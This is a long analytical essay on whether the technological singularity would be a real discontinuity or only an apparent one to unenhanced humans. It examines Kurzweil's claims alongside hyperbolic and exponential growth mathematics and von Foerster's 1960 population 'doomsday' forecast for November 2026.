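# Whether the Technological Singularity Is a Real Break or Only Looks Like One to Unmodified Humans

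## The claim that machine-speed change will look like a break to biological humans

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machines take over much of the inventing and technology changes faster than people can absorb or foresee. Writers have discussed versions of the idea since the 1950s. They disagree about what would drive the change (faster computers, more intelligent ones, or technology in general) and about whether people would take part in it or only watch. They also disagree about whether "singularity" is the right word. Mathematicians and physicists use it for a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, and it is not obvious that any historical event should be called one.

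The best-known version of this claim comes from the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that before the middle of this century technology will grow so steeply that its curve will look almost vertical. He wrote that the growth rates will stay mathematically finite, but that the changes will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history" from "the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity". Strictly, he added, there will be "no discontinuity, no rupture". He attributed the apparent break to "our currently limited framework", and stressed "currently" because he expects people to merge with their technology and become able to understand far more.

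Those two passages describe slightly different viewpoints. One is that of anyone in 2005 looking at a curve that extends into the future, and the other is that of people who live through the change without having altered their brains. Change that looks abrupt from forty years away can feel ordinary when it arrives, so the two viewpoints need separate tests. Most of what follows concerns the second viewpoint, that of the unmodified observer. This is a human who watches technological change from outside, with a brain that has not been sped up, extended with implants or copied into a computer. An insider, by contrast, is a mind that runs on computers and takes part in the accelerated change.

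Kurzweil gave something closer to a criterion in the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*. He described machines that match the range of human intelligence as only a precursor to the singularity, which comes when machines redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles and technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He dated this to 2045, and estimated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

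By this criterion, the singularity depends on how fast technology changes relative to how fast an observer can keep up. A faster observer would therefore date it later than a slower one, and an observer who sped up along with the machines might never reach it. Kurzweil seems to accept this. In an imagined dialogue at the end of *The Six Epochs*, a machine character from 2048 assures a woman from 2004 that she will be able to understand what it is doing if she really wants to, and the way to do so turns out to be enhancement.

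Kurzweil also imagined 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than a human scientist and working 1,000 times faster. One calendar year would be like a millennium for them. If they were a million times faster, an hour would hold about a century of work (a million hours is 114 years). Kurzweil raised intelligence and speed together in both cases, but the time conversions depend only on speed.

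### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The idea that the singularity is an appearance is older than Kurzweil. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology and changes in the way people live give "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs as people knew them could not go on.

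Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence. Kurzweil printed a shortened version as von Neumann's own words, without the phrase about the mode of human life, and took it to mean that progress is exponential. But Ulam was reporting a conversation, and it is unclear from the sentence which of the two men supplied the word "singularity". The sentence doesn't mention a growth curve or intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science, which suggests that they discussed human interests and values as much as machinery. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, which is very different from a curve climbing steadily towards infinity. We don't know whether either man had the technical sense in mind.

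A few years later, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He declined to guess what principles the later machines would use, since other machines would have designed them.

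This reasoning does not depend on how fast circuits switch. If each generation of machines needed fifty years to design the next, intelligence would still climb past the human level, but unmodified observers would have half a century to get used to each step. Good's loop leads to Kurzweil's apparent rupture only if the loop also runs quickly.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, that people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such experiments much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one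 between humans and the lower animals. Vinge wrote that, from the human point of view, the old rules would vanish "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He thought it fair to call this a singularity because it would force people to discard their existing models of the world, which is a reason based more on prediction than on speed.

He added that he would have been surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge kept to those dates in his notes for a conference talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010).

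Vinge also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to concern normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity, and thought rapid progress without them would bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. By his usage, technology could therefore advance too fast for any unmodified human to follow without there being a singularity. Kurzweil's criterion describes something fairly close to that glut. The two men expected much the same course of events, since Kurzweil also puts self-improving machines at the centre of it, but they disagree about which feature makes it a singularity.

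### Rival meanings of the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, was irritated by how many meanings "singularity" had acquired, and he sorted them into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Accelerating Change school, which he associated with Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development, while people intuitively expect change to continue at its past rate. Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. The Intelligence Explosion school follows Good's feedback loop.

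Yudkowsky argued that the schools' modest core claims support each other but their strong claims conflict. A forecast that extends today's exponential trends to 2099 contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim that, once such minds exist, progress speeds up to the timescale of transistors and outpaces the old trend.

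Kurzweil's version contains this conflict. He needs smooth curves to name a date, and he needs machines that invent at machine speed to explain why unmodified observers fall behind. *The Six Epochs* reconciles the two by treating the takeover by machines as a continuation of the existing trend, since human inventors would at some point have become too slow to sustain the acceleration. Yudkowsky reads the same takeover as the moment when the trend breaks upward. If Kurzweil is right, an insider who measured progress across the handover would find no kink in the curve, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, anybody could find one in the data, enhanced or not.

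Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected a longer list of nine meanings.

| Meaning | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of further technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
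| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics |
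| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it starts to slow |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date |

According to Sandberg, few people, if any, find a mathematical singularity plausible, but the word "singularity" leads readers to assume that every version of the idea involves one, and so to dismiss them all as unphysical. That assumption is wrong about Kurzweil, who said explicitly that his growth rates are finite.

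Sandberg filed Kurzweil under accelerating change, but the claim about unmodified observers does not really fit that meaning or any of the other eight. Eight of the nine meanings describe the process itself. Only the prediction horizon concerns what people know, and predicting is a different ability from following. A weak chess player watching Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, cannot follow the reasons for its moves but can predict with some confidence that it will beat an amateur opponent. Conversely, people may understand every new invention soon after it appears without having foreseen any of them.

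Eden (2016) made a third attempt to organize the competing accounts in *The Singularity Controversy*, written for the Sapience Project, a London think tank. He concluded that all careful accounts share three elements: acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. By discontinuity he meant a turning point in human history, and he traced the singularity metaphor to black holes rather than to mathematics. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence without discontinuity, since Chaisson sees no reason to rank the next step above earlier leaps in complexity, such as the emergence of life.

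Kurzweil's view is hard to fit to this definition. "Discontinuity" can mean an infinite value, a sudden jump, or a change from one growth regime to another. He explicitly rules out an infinite value, his denial of any mathematical rupture seems to rule out a jump, and his insistence that the trend continues leaves little room for a new regime. That leaves a discontinuity in the experience of unmodified humans.

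The size of the unmodified group depends on another of Eden's distinctions. In some accounts, artificial intelligence surpasses humans who stay as they are, so everyone is an unmodified observer. In others, people amplify their own intelligence with technology. Kurzweil's account is of the second kind. He expects no distinction between human and machine after the singularity, so the unmodified observers in his account are the people who declined to be modified.

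### Speed explosion and intelligence explosion

Good's loop concerns the growth of machine intelligence, while Kurzweil's criterion concerns the speed of change. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separated these ideas by distinguishing an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, from a speed explosion, in which they design ever faster ones. He credited the argument for a speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and quoted a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.

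The argument starts from the observation that computing speed doubles at regular intervals, say every two years of design work. Suppose machines of human-level intelligence take over the design. The first doubling takes them two calendar years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four, so if nothing interfered, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers then combines this speed explosion with an intelligence explosion. If each new machine were also 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within those four years. He grants that this combined process would deserve the name "singularity". Physical limits will prevent it, since no computer can be infinitely fast. But he thinks human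 brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, so both speed and intelligence might still rise far beyond the human range before reaching them.

The intelligence explosion and the speed explosion are logically independent. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence, so running the same mind a thousand times faster would not make it more intelligent. Each generation of machines could also be more intelligent than the last without being faster. Chalmers reserves "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, whether or not machines also get faster.

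The claim about unmodified observers doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a speed explosion. Imagine a large workforce of engineers no cleverer than today's who run on computers at a million times human speed, and suppose that this ratio never improves. Every growth rate would be finite, but if their inventions reached the world as quickly as they thought of them, people with ordinary brains would still fall further behind every day.

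It is unclear whether this would be as strange as Kurzweil suggests. Vinge called a sped-up human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was a good guide to what was coming. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. If the engineers are only faster than humans, an unmodified observer could in principle understand any one of their inventions, given time to study it, but would fall behind as new ones accumulated. Inventions from much more intelligent minds might remain incomprehensible to that observer however long the machines paused to let people catch up.

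### The argument in five steps

Many definitions of the singularity, Yudkowsky complained, lack separate premises and conclusions. Kurzweil's claim does have them, though they are scattered through his chapter, and his choice of word supplies the last step. Put in order:

1. Electronic circuits work vastly faster than the neurons of a human brain.
2. Once minds running on circuits do the inventing, technology will change at a matching pace.
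3. Unmodified humans can follow change only up to a limited pace.
4. Technological change will therefore outrun unmodified humans, and to them it will look like a break in history.
5. "Singularity" is therefore the right name for it.

Few people dispute (1) as a statement about components, where Kurzweil puts the ratio in the millions. The argument depends mostly on premise (2), which claims more than *The Six Epochs* supports. Kurzweil wrote there that human mental speeds will no longer limit the rate of technological change, which leaves open whether other limits will remain. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats improvements in AI software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops, and expects the longest delays in production because it requires building new factories.

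There is also some tension between (2) and (3), because the change will look like a break only if people are too slow to follow it but no longer delay it. Kurzweil considered the objection that acceleration must stop once it becomes too fast for humans to follow, and answered that machines will be doing the work by then. This answer works only if people are no longer part of the process. Where humans still have to test a drug, approve a building or decide to buy a product, their slowness holds the technology back, so the more firmly (3) holds, the weaker (2) becomes.

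The word "follow" in (3) is also ambiguous. It could mean understanding how new technology works, keeping track of what exists, or adjusting one's life in time. Most people already fail by the first standard, since very few could explain the processor in their own phone, but this does not make them feel that history has ruptured. For (4) to be true, unmodified observers would have to fail by one of the other two standards.

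Kurzweil's own description of biological humans' future makes the claim less certain. He wrote that superhuman intelligences will look to them like devoted servants, and that fulfilling human wishes will take up a trivial part of the machines' powers. People looked after in this way might see very little of the change. Even after machines had far outpaced them, they could report that life was much the same as before, except that they were better cared for.

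An apparent break can also occur without machine-speed change. Sandberg formalised an idea of Yudkowsky's in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises linearly, as a + bt, where t is time. People are poor at noticing differences between machines much less intelligent than themselves, but much better at noticing differences near their own level. If the impression a machine makes grows as the exponential of its intelligence, e^(a+bt), observers will report a long flat stretch and then a startling leap, even though the machines improve by the same amount every year. So if people one day say that history seems to have broken, that will be weak evidence for (1) and (2), because a steady climb past the human level would produce the same reports.

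The step from (4) to (5) is about language, and (4) could be true while (5) is false. The step needs a premise about naming, either that a thing may be named for how it looks to one group of observers or that a close enough resemblance to a mathematical singularity will do. Chalmers relies on resemblance when he calls the name "not altogether inappropriate" for a process that stops at physical limits. Kurzweil relies partly on appearance and partly on a comparison with black holes. He likens the difficulty of seeing past the coming change to the event horizon, the boundary that hides what lies inside a black hole. Conversely, (5) could be true and (4) false. If progress really did break away from its old trend at the handover to machines, the data alone might justify the name, whatever unmodified observers had noticed.

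## Which growth curves contain a singular point

Kurzweil calls the coming change a singularity, a term also used in mathematics, where the standard example is y = 1/x. When x is 0.1, y is 10, and when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. A small enough positive x makes y larger than any number we choose. At x = 0 the formula has no value, because division by zero is undefined. Mathematicians call x = 0 a singular point of the function. They also call some other kinds of points singular, but this is the kind that matters for runaway growth.

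If x is the time left until some date, y = 1/x describes a quantity that becomes infinite on that date, which is called a finite-time singularity. A curve can be steep at a point without being singular there. At x = 0.001, for example, this curve is extremely steep, but y has a finite value of 1,000.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose that a quantity x (people, economic output, computing speed) grows in proportion to its own size:

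dx/dt = kx

Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = kx, where dx/dt is the growth per year and k is a constant percentage. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.02 a year, x doubles roughly every 35 years, reaching about 7.4 after 100 years and about 485 million after 1,000. The formula gives a finite value for every date, so an exponential curve has no singular point.

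Now suppose that growth responds a little more than proportionally to size:

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε), with ε above zero

The percentage growth rate is now kx^ε, which rises as x rises. This is hyperbolic growth, and its solution is x = (x₀^(−ε) − εkt)^(−1/ε). The expression in the first pair of brackets shrinks steadily until it reaches zero at

T = 1/(εkx₀^ε)

At that date the formula breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. With x₀ = 1, k = 0.02 and ε = 1, the date is year 50. The quantity doubles by year 25, again by year 37.5 and again by year 43.75, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The speed explosion that Chalmers described follows the same series, except that its first doubling takes two years instead of 25. With ε = 0.1 the formula blows up at year 500, and with ε = 0.01 at year 5,000. Any positive ε gives a date, provided that it stays positive until then.

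It can be very hard to tell from a record of past growth whether ε is zero. After 50 years, the exponential above reaches 2.72 and the hyperbola with ε = 0.1 reaches 2.87, a gap of about 5%. Historical estimates of population or output are often off by more than that.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows how much can depend on this exponent. In its model, human engineers improve AI at a constant percentage rate until it matches them, and then AI takes over the engineering and grows in proportion to the square of its own level, which corresponds to ε = 1. For an illustrative calculation, Kendiukhov assumed that processor performance doubles every 18 months and that humans start out 100 times more intelligent than the machines. The machines then take about ten years to catch up and another 2.2 years to reach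 infinity. With the same growth rate at the handover but ε = 0.1, the last stage takes about 22 years. Kendiukhov also pointed out that the trend before the handover cannot determine the exponent, because several different laws fit it equally well.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil wrote that technologies often show "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. If growth starts at 2% a year and that rate also rises by 2% a year, the formula is x = e^(e^(0.02t) − 1). This gives about 595 after 100 years, about 2 × 10²³ after 200, and a number with more than 9,500 digits after 500, which is still finite. Kendiukhov derived the same kind of curve by letting AI's growth rate depend on the logarithm of its intelligence, and noted that it never reaches a singularity.

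| Growth law | Value in year 25 | Value in year 100 | Singular point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.6 | 7.4 | None |
| Double exponential | 1.9 | 595 | None |
| Hyperbolic, ε = 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.3 | Year 500 |
| Hyperbolic, ε = 1 | 2.0 | No value | Year 50 |

The hyperbola with ε = 0.1 grows far more slowly than the double exponential for almost all of its 500 years. It overtakes the double exponential only in a final instant much shorter than the time light takes to cross an atomic nucleus. People living under the two curves could not tell which had the singular point by which felt more explosive. A rupture in the experience of unmodified observers can therefore occur without a singular point in the formula, and vice versa.

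One pair of figures in *The Six Epochs* might suggest that Kurzweil's curve does have a date. Measuring progress at the rate of the year 2000, he expected twenty years' worth in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same amount again in only seven. If these intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and infinite progress would arrive in 2028. But Kurzweil's stated rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule the successive intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit, so the curve contains no date at which progress becomes infinite. (His "knee of the curve" isn't a singular point either, since it is a feature of the plot.)

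*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, distinguishes two types of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The paper's simplest case of Type I is an economy where machines do every task, so output is proportional to the stock of machines multiplied by the level of technology. If technology improves by a constant percentage each year, the machine stock grows at an ever higher rate, and output follows a double exponential. A double exponential of Kurzweil's kind is therefore Type I. An ordinary exponential is neither type, because its growth rate is constant.

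### A population singularity dated 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made the best-known forecast of a finite-time singularity. They calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

Von Foerster and his colleagues started from the equation dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. In most species, crowding lowers a because animals compete for food and attract predators, so the population levels off. The researchers thought humans might differ because people communicate and can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play better, so they let a rise with N, as a = a₀N^ε in the notation used above, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

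To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the values that gave the smallest squared errors. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.990

where τ is the number of years left until the singular date. The exponent corresponds to an ε of about 1.01. The date came out at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. The 13th was also von Foerster's birthday, and according to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026) the *New York Times* reported at the time that he had chosen it from within the range for its symbolism.

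On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the singular point. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. With the 1960 paper's figure for land area, the formula gives one person per square metre of land about eleven hours before the end. The 1960 paper said that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

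"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" defends its extrapolation on the grounds that it goes only 4% beyond the last data point. Those 68 years are about 4% of two millennia, but during them the population given by the formula rises from under three billion to infinity. Measured by population, then, nearly all of the curve lies outside the data. The formula also fails when extended backwards, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, which the paper notes was several times any estimate of the age of the universe.

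The formula did well for some decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who wrote in *Science* that hyperbolic growth consistently beat conventional demographic projections, which kept falling short in the 1960s and 1970s. Umpleby's 1987 contribution to *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. Other accounts have population falling behind from about 1993. Different population estimates could explain this small disagreement.

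The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula predicted only about 1.5% for that year and did not reach 2.3% until about 1984. Population therefore pulled ahead of the formula in the 1960s and lost that lead over the next few decades. The number of people stayed close to the hyperbola long after the growth rate had stopped rising. By 2024, 8.2 billion people were alive, while the formula predicted 63 billion.

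ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the usual explanations for falling birth rates: family planning, women's education, better contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which meant parents needed fewer births to have the same number of surviving children. None of these is a shortage of food or space. The link between a larger, richer population and faster growth weakened as people had fewer children.

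The 1960 paper had allowed for something like this. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had in the previous two millennia, and its last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to cut the birth rate by about half. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026), puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 rate. Some governments, including China's, did impose limits, but most of the causes on ČT24's list operated without central control.

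Kosmo puts the world's population on November 13, 2026, the predicted doomsday, at about 8.3 billion. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" on the limits of forecasting. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen had told DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster's 1960 paper described population growth correctly just as that description was ceasing to hold. Birchenall said that von Foerster had assumed the demographic conditions of his own time were permanent. He added that someone extending Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000. El Periódico de Ceuta's *El fin del mundo del 13 de noviembre de 2026* (2026) reports that Birchenall urges the same caution about forecasts of technological progress and AI.

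Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha argued that von Foerster never believed population would run away in 2026 and expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. The text of the 1960 paper mostly supports this reading, although it also describes the control mechanism as extraordinarily difficult to establish. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse was harsher, arguing that von Foerster picked an equation that was bound to produce a doomsday and that how a model is built determines the conclusions it can produce, according to the summary of his essay in Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026).

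Woolhouse is right that a hyperbola with a positive ε must become infinite at some finite date. The data could still have been inconsistent with such a curve, for instance by fitting an ε of zero better, but they were not. However, the date is less certain than the stated error suggests. *End of the world in 2026*, an online page that lets readers adjust the equation, reports a reasonably good fit with a singular date around 2100. The quoted margin of 5.5 years covers only the scatter of the estimates around one formula, not the possibility that the formula is wrong.

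### What an infinite value can mean

A singular date can be read as a failure of the model. Infinite numbers of people or machines are physically impossible, so the formula must stop describing the world before then. Demographers objected to the 1960 paper along these lines. According to Kosmo, they argued that the doubling time cannot shrink indefinitely because a pregnancy lasts about nine months. By the formula, doublings would have become shorter than a pregnancy around spring 2025, about eighteen months before the singular date.

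Computers face the same kind of limit at a far smaller scale. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could carry out at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, because the energy in its matter limits how fast its state can change. The design cycle would reach its limit sooner. In the speed explosion with a first doubling of two years, the sixtieth doubling would have to happen in about the time light takes to cross a three-centimetre chip. Kendiukhov accepts that such limits rule out infinite intelligence, but considers them so far above the human level that a model can leave them out. He may be right for rough dates, since a hyperbola passes nearly all of its finite values just before T, but a model without the limits cannot establish that the infinity is real.

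Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, trace the infinity to a mathematical convenience, the treatment of time as continuous. They model innovation as the recombination of existing things. For population, the relevant combinations are pairs of people, and the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the population. In continuous time this produces a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a particular date, but if the model moves forward in fixed steps, growth is still explosive and the population stays finite at every date.

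With the earlier values of ε = 1 and k = 0.02, the continuous formula becomes infinite in year 50. If x instead grows once a year, by 0.02x², it reaches about 18 in year 50, 575 in year 55 and 22 billion in year 58. After that, each step roughly squares x and divides the result by 50, so growth is double exponential. The same growth rule therefore produces Type II in continuous time and Type I in yearly steps.

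This is a good reason not to take the population date literally, since births need some minimum time. It is less decisive for machines that redesign themselves, because the result depends on steps of fixed length, and in a speed explosion the steps keep getting shorter. (How this affects time as the machines count it depends on the choice of clock.) Excluding that singularity requires a shortest possible step, which has to come from physics because the discrete model alone does not provide one.

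Bellina and colleagues also fitted hyperbolas to two lists of milestones in the history of the universe and of life, and got singular dates of 2029 and 2027. Taken at face value, both curves imply that events on the scale of the Cambrian explosion should now happen about once a year or more often. The paper warns against using its parameters for long-term prediction, because the continuous and discrete versions diverge near the singularity. Its most direct measure of technology, the number of US patents, has grown exponentially since about 1860.

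Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette are the main advocates of reading the date instead as a warning that the growth regime will change. They argued in 2001 that singularities are idealisations never present in reality. In the passage that Kendiukhov quotes, they say that singularities nevertheless "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", much as in a phase transition. The comparison with physics has some merit. In theory, an infinitely large magnet has an infinite response at a certain temperature. A real magnet's response has only a large finite peak, but its behaviour does change around that temperature. Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to both world population and economic output, and expected the transition in 2052, give or take ten years.

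This reading contains a sound argument. If a quantity really follows a hyperbola, and infinity is impossible, the trend must break before the singular date. An exponential, by contrast, can in principle run for any length of time before it meets a limit. But the argument gives only the latest date by which the trend must break. It doesn't establish whether growth will then speed up or slow down, or whether anyone will experience the change as a rupture.

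The argument requires population growth to change regime before 2026, but leaves much open about how that happens. The change came well before then. Growth slowed over several decades because of ordinary decisions about family size. Few people who lived through the 1960s would say the human population passed through a singularity then, although in one respect that was the closest it came.

### Roodman's model of world output

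In the most careful later attempt, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), the economist David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic law to estimates of gross world product over about 12,000 years. He added random shocks, so the model produced a spread of possible histories instead of a single curve. Its median date for infinite output was 2047, within Johansen and Sornette's range.

Roodman took the result as evidence that the world economy is unstable in the long run and doesn't naturally settle into steady growth, but he didn't expect infinite output. When he allowed for the depletion of natural resources, an explosion could turn into a collapse. His model therefore fits the change-of-regime reading, though it doesn't make growth the more likely outcome.

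In the main reply, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that output figures for thousands of years ago are largely guesswork, and that a few separate periods of roughly exponential growth could explain the record about as well as one hyperbola. If so, the past contains a few changes of growth regime, and fitting a single curve through them would produce a meaningless singular date. Growth in world output has also not accelerated in recent decades, and was faster in the 1960s than it has been since.

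Alexander (2019), in *1960*, had already offered an explanation for that failure. For most of history, more people meant more inventors, and their inventions let the population grow further. Once population growth slowed, extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors at the old rate, and hyperbolic growth ended. He suggested that AI might revive it, since money can buy computers that do research. This answers the objection that recent growth has been steady by explaining why the feedback stopped and how it could restart. It doesn't answer Garfinkel's doubt about whether the ancient data ever showed a hyperbola, and it depends on a claim about what AI can do instead of an extrapolation from history.

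If an infinite value only shows where a formula breaks down, the singular point is a feature of the formula, and there is no reason to name a period of history after it. Reading the point as a change of regime can justify the word "singularity", provided that growth is hyperbolic and a transition occurs near the singular date. Kurzweil cannot use this justification for the curves he describes, because neither an exponential nor a double exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. His date of 2045 depends on the multiple of human intelligence he chose as a threshold, and a different multiple would have given a different year on the same smooth curve.

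## Why change looks steep ahead and flat behind

Kurzweil's curves have no singular date, but in *The Six Epochs* he wrote that technological change was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and after which it soon turns explosive. Such a knee isn't a property of exponential growth, though it is easy to see one in his graph, where the line stays close to the horizontal axis for a while and then climbs steeply.

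### An exponential has no knee

Suppose that a quantity equals e^(kt) at time t. If we start the clock a years later, the formula becomes

e^(k(t+a)) = e^(ka) × e^(kt)

Since e^(ka) is a constant, starting the clock a years later has the same effect as renumbering the vertical axis. Suppose the curve had a knee at time t₀. Renumbering the axis would leave the knee at t₀, but starting the clock a years later would move it to t₀ − a. The knee would have to be at two different times, so the curve can't have one.

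The knee that readers see in an exponential curve depends on where the graph ends. If the vertical axis stops at the curve's last value, the curve reaches a tenth of the full height about 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge, whatever the dates. For something that doubles every year, a graph that ends in 2005 seems to take off around 2002. If the graph extends to 2025, the take-off seems to come around 2022, and 2002 is well within the flat part.

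Exponential growth looks steeper ahead than behind from any date. If a quantity doubles every decade and stands at 1 today, it stood at ⅛ thirty years ago and will stand at 8 in thirty years. It gained ⅞ over the past thirty years and will gain 7 over the next thirty, which is eight times as much. In general, if a quantity grows exponentially at rate k, its gain over the next T years is e^(kT) times its gain over the last T years. An observer in 1900 would have found the same ratio as an observer in 2000, so a steep view ahead doesn't show that anyone lives at a special moment.

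Unlike an ordinary exponential, a double exponential looks steeper to later observers than to earlier ones. But its growth rate is itself an exponential, so the rate has no knee either.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000, or about a thousand times as much as the twentieth century. If the rate doubles every decade, as his rule has it, and we count each decade at the rate it reaches at its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the area under the curve 2^(t/10) over a hundred years:

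(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

End-of-decade counting also reproduces two of his other figures, which suggests that he used it. It gives twenty years' worth of progress for the twentieth century and a century's worth between 2000 and 2025. Smooth growth would give about 14 years and 67 years instead. The headline figure is therefore more than a third too high for a smooth curve, though this hardly matters for a claim that large.

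The thousandfold ratio between the centuries doesn't depend on how we count. It is the e^(kT) of the lopsided view, with T set to a hundred years. Anyone who applied Kurzweil's rule in 1900 would have found the same ratio between the twentieth century and the nineteenth. The ratio follows from the doubling time Kurzweil assumed, so it isn't evidence for that doubling time.

By the smooth count, his rule implies that the world made about 73 years of progress between 2000 and 2026, roughly five times as much as in the entire twentieth century. Computing power has grown by far more than that, but the rule concerns how often people replace their basic technical approaches, and it is hard to think of enough inventions to support that figure.

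### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that an exponential curve on an ordinary graph appears to go vertical at whatever date the graph ends. When the graph runs ten years longer, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, as a series of drawings by Philip Winston illustrates. Kelly called the singularity a phantom that travels with the observer. He thought it would have seemed near at any time in the past, and he expected charts made in 3006 to show it still approaching.

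In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded most of the mathematics, agreeing that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He said he meant to compare it to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity.

He gave the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network again doubled three times, from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic graph, but the later one changed the world far more.

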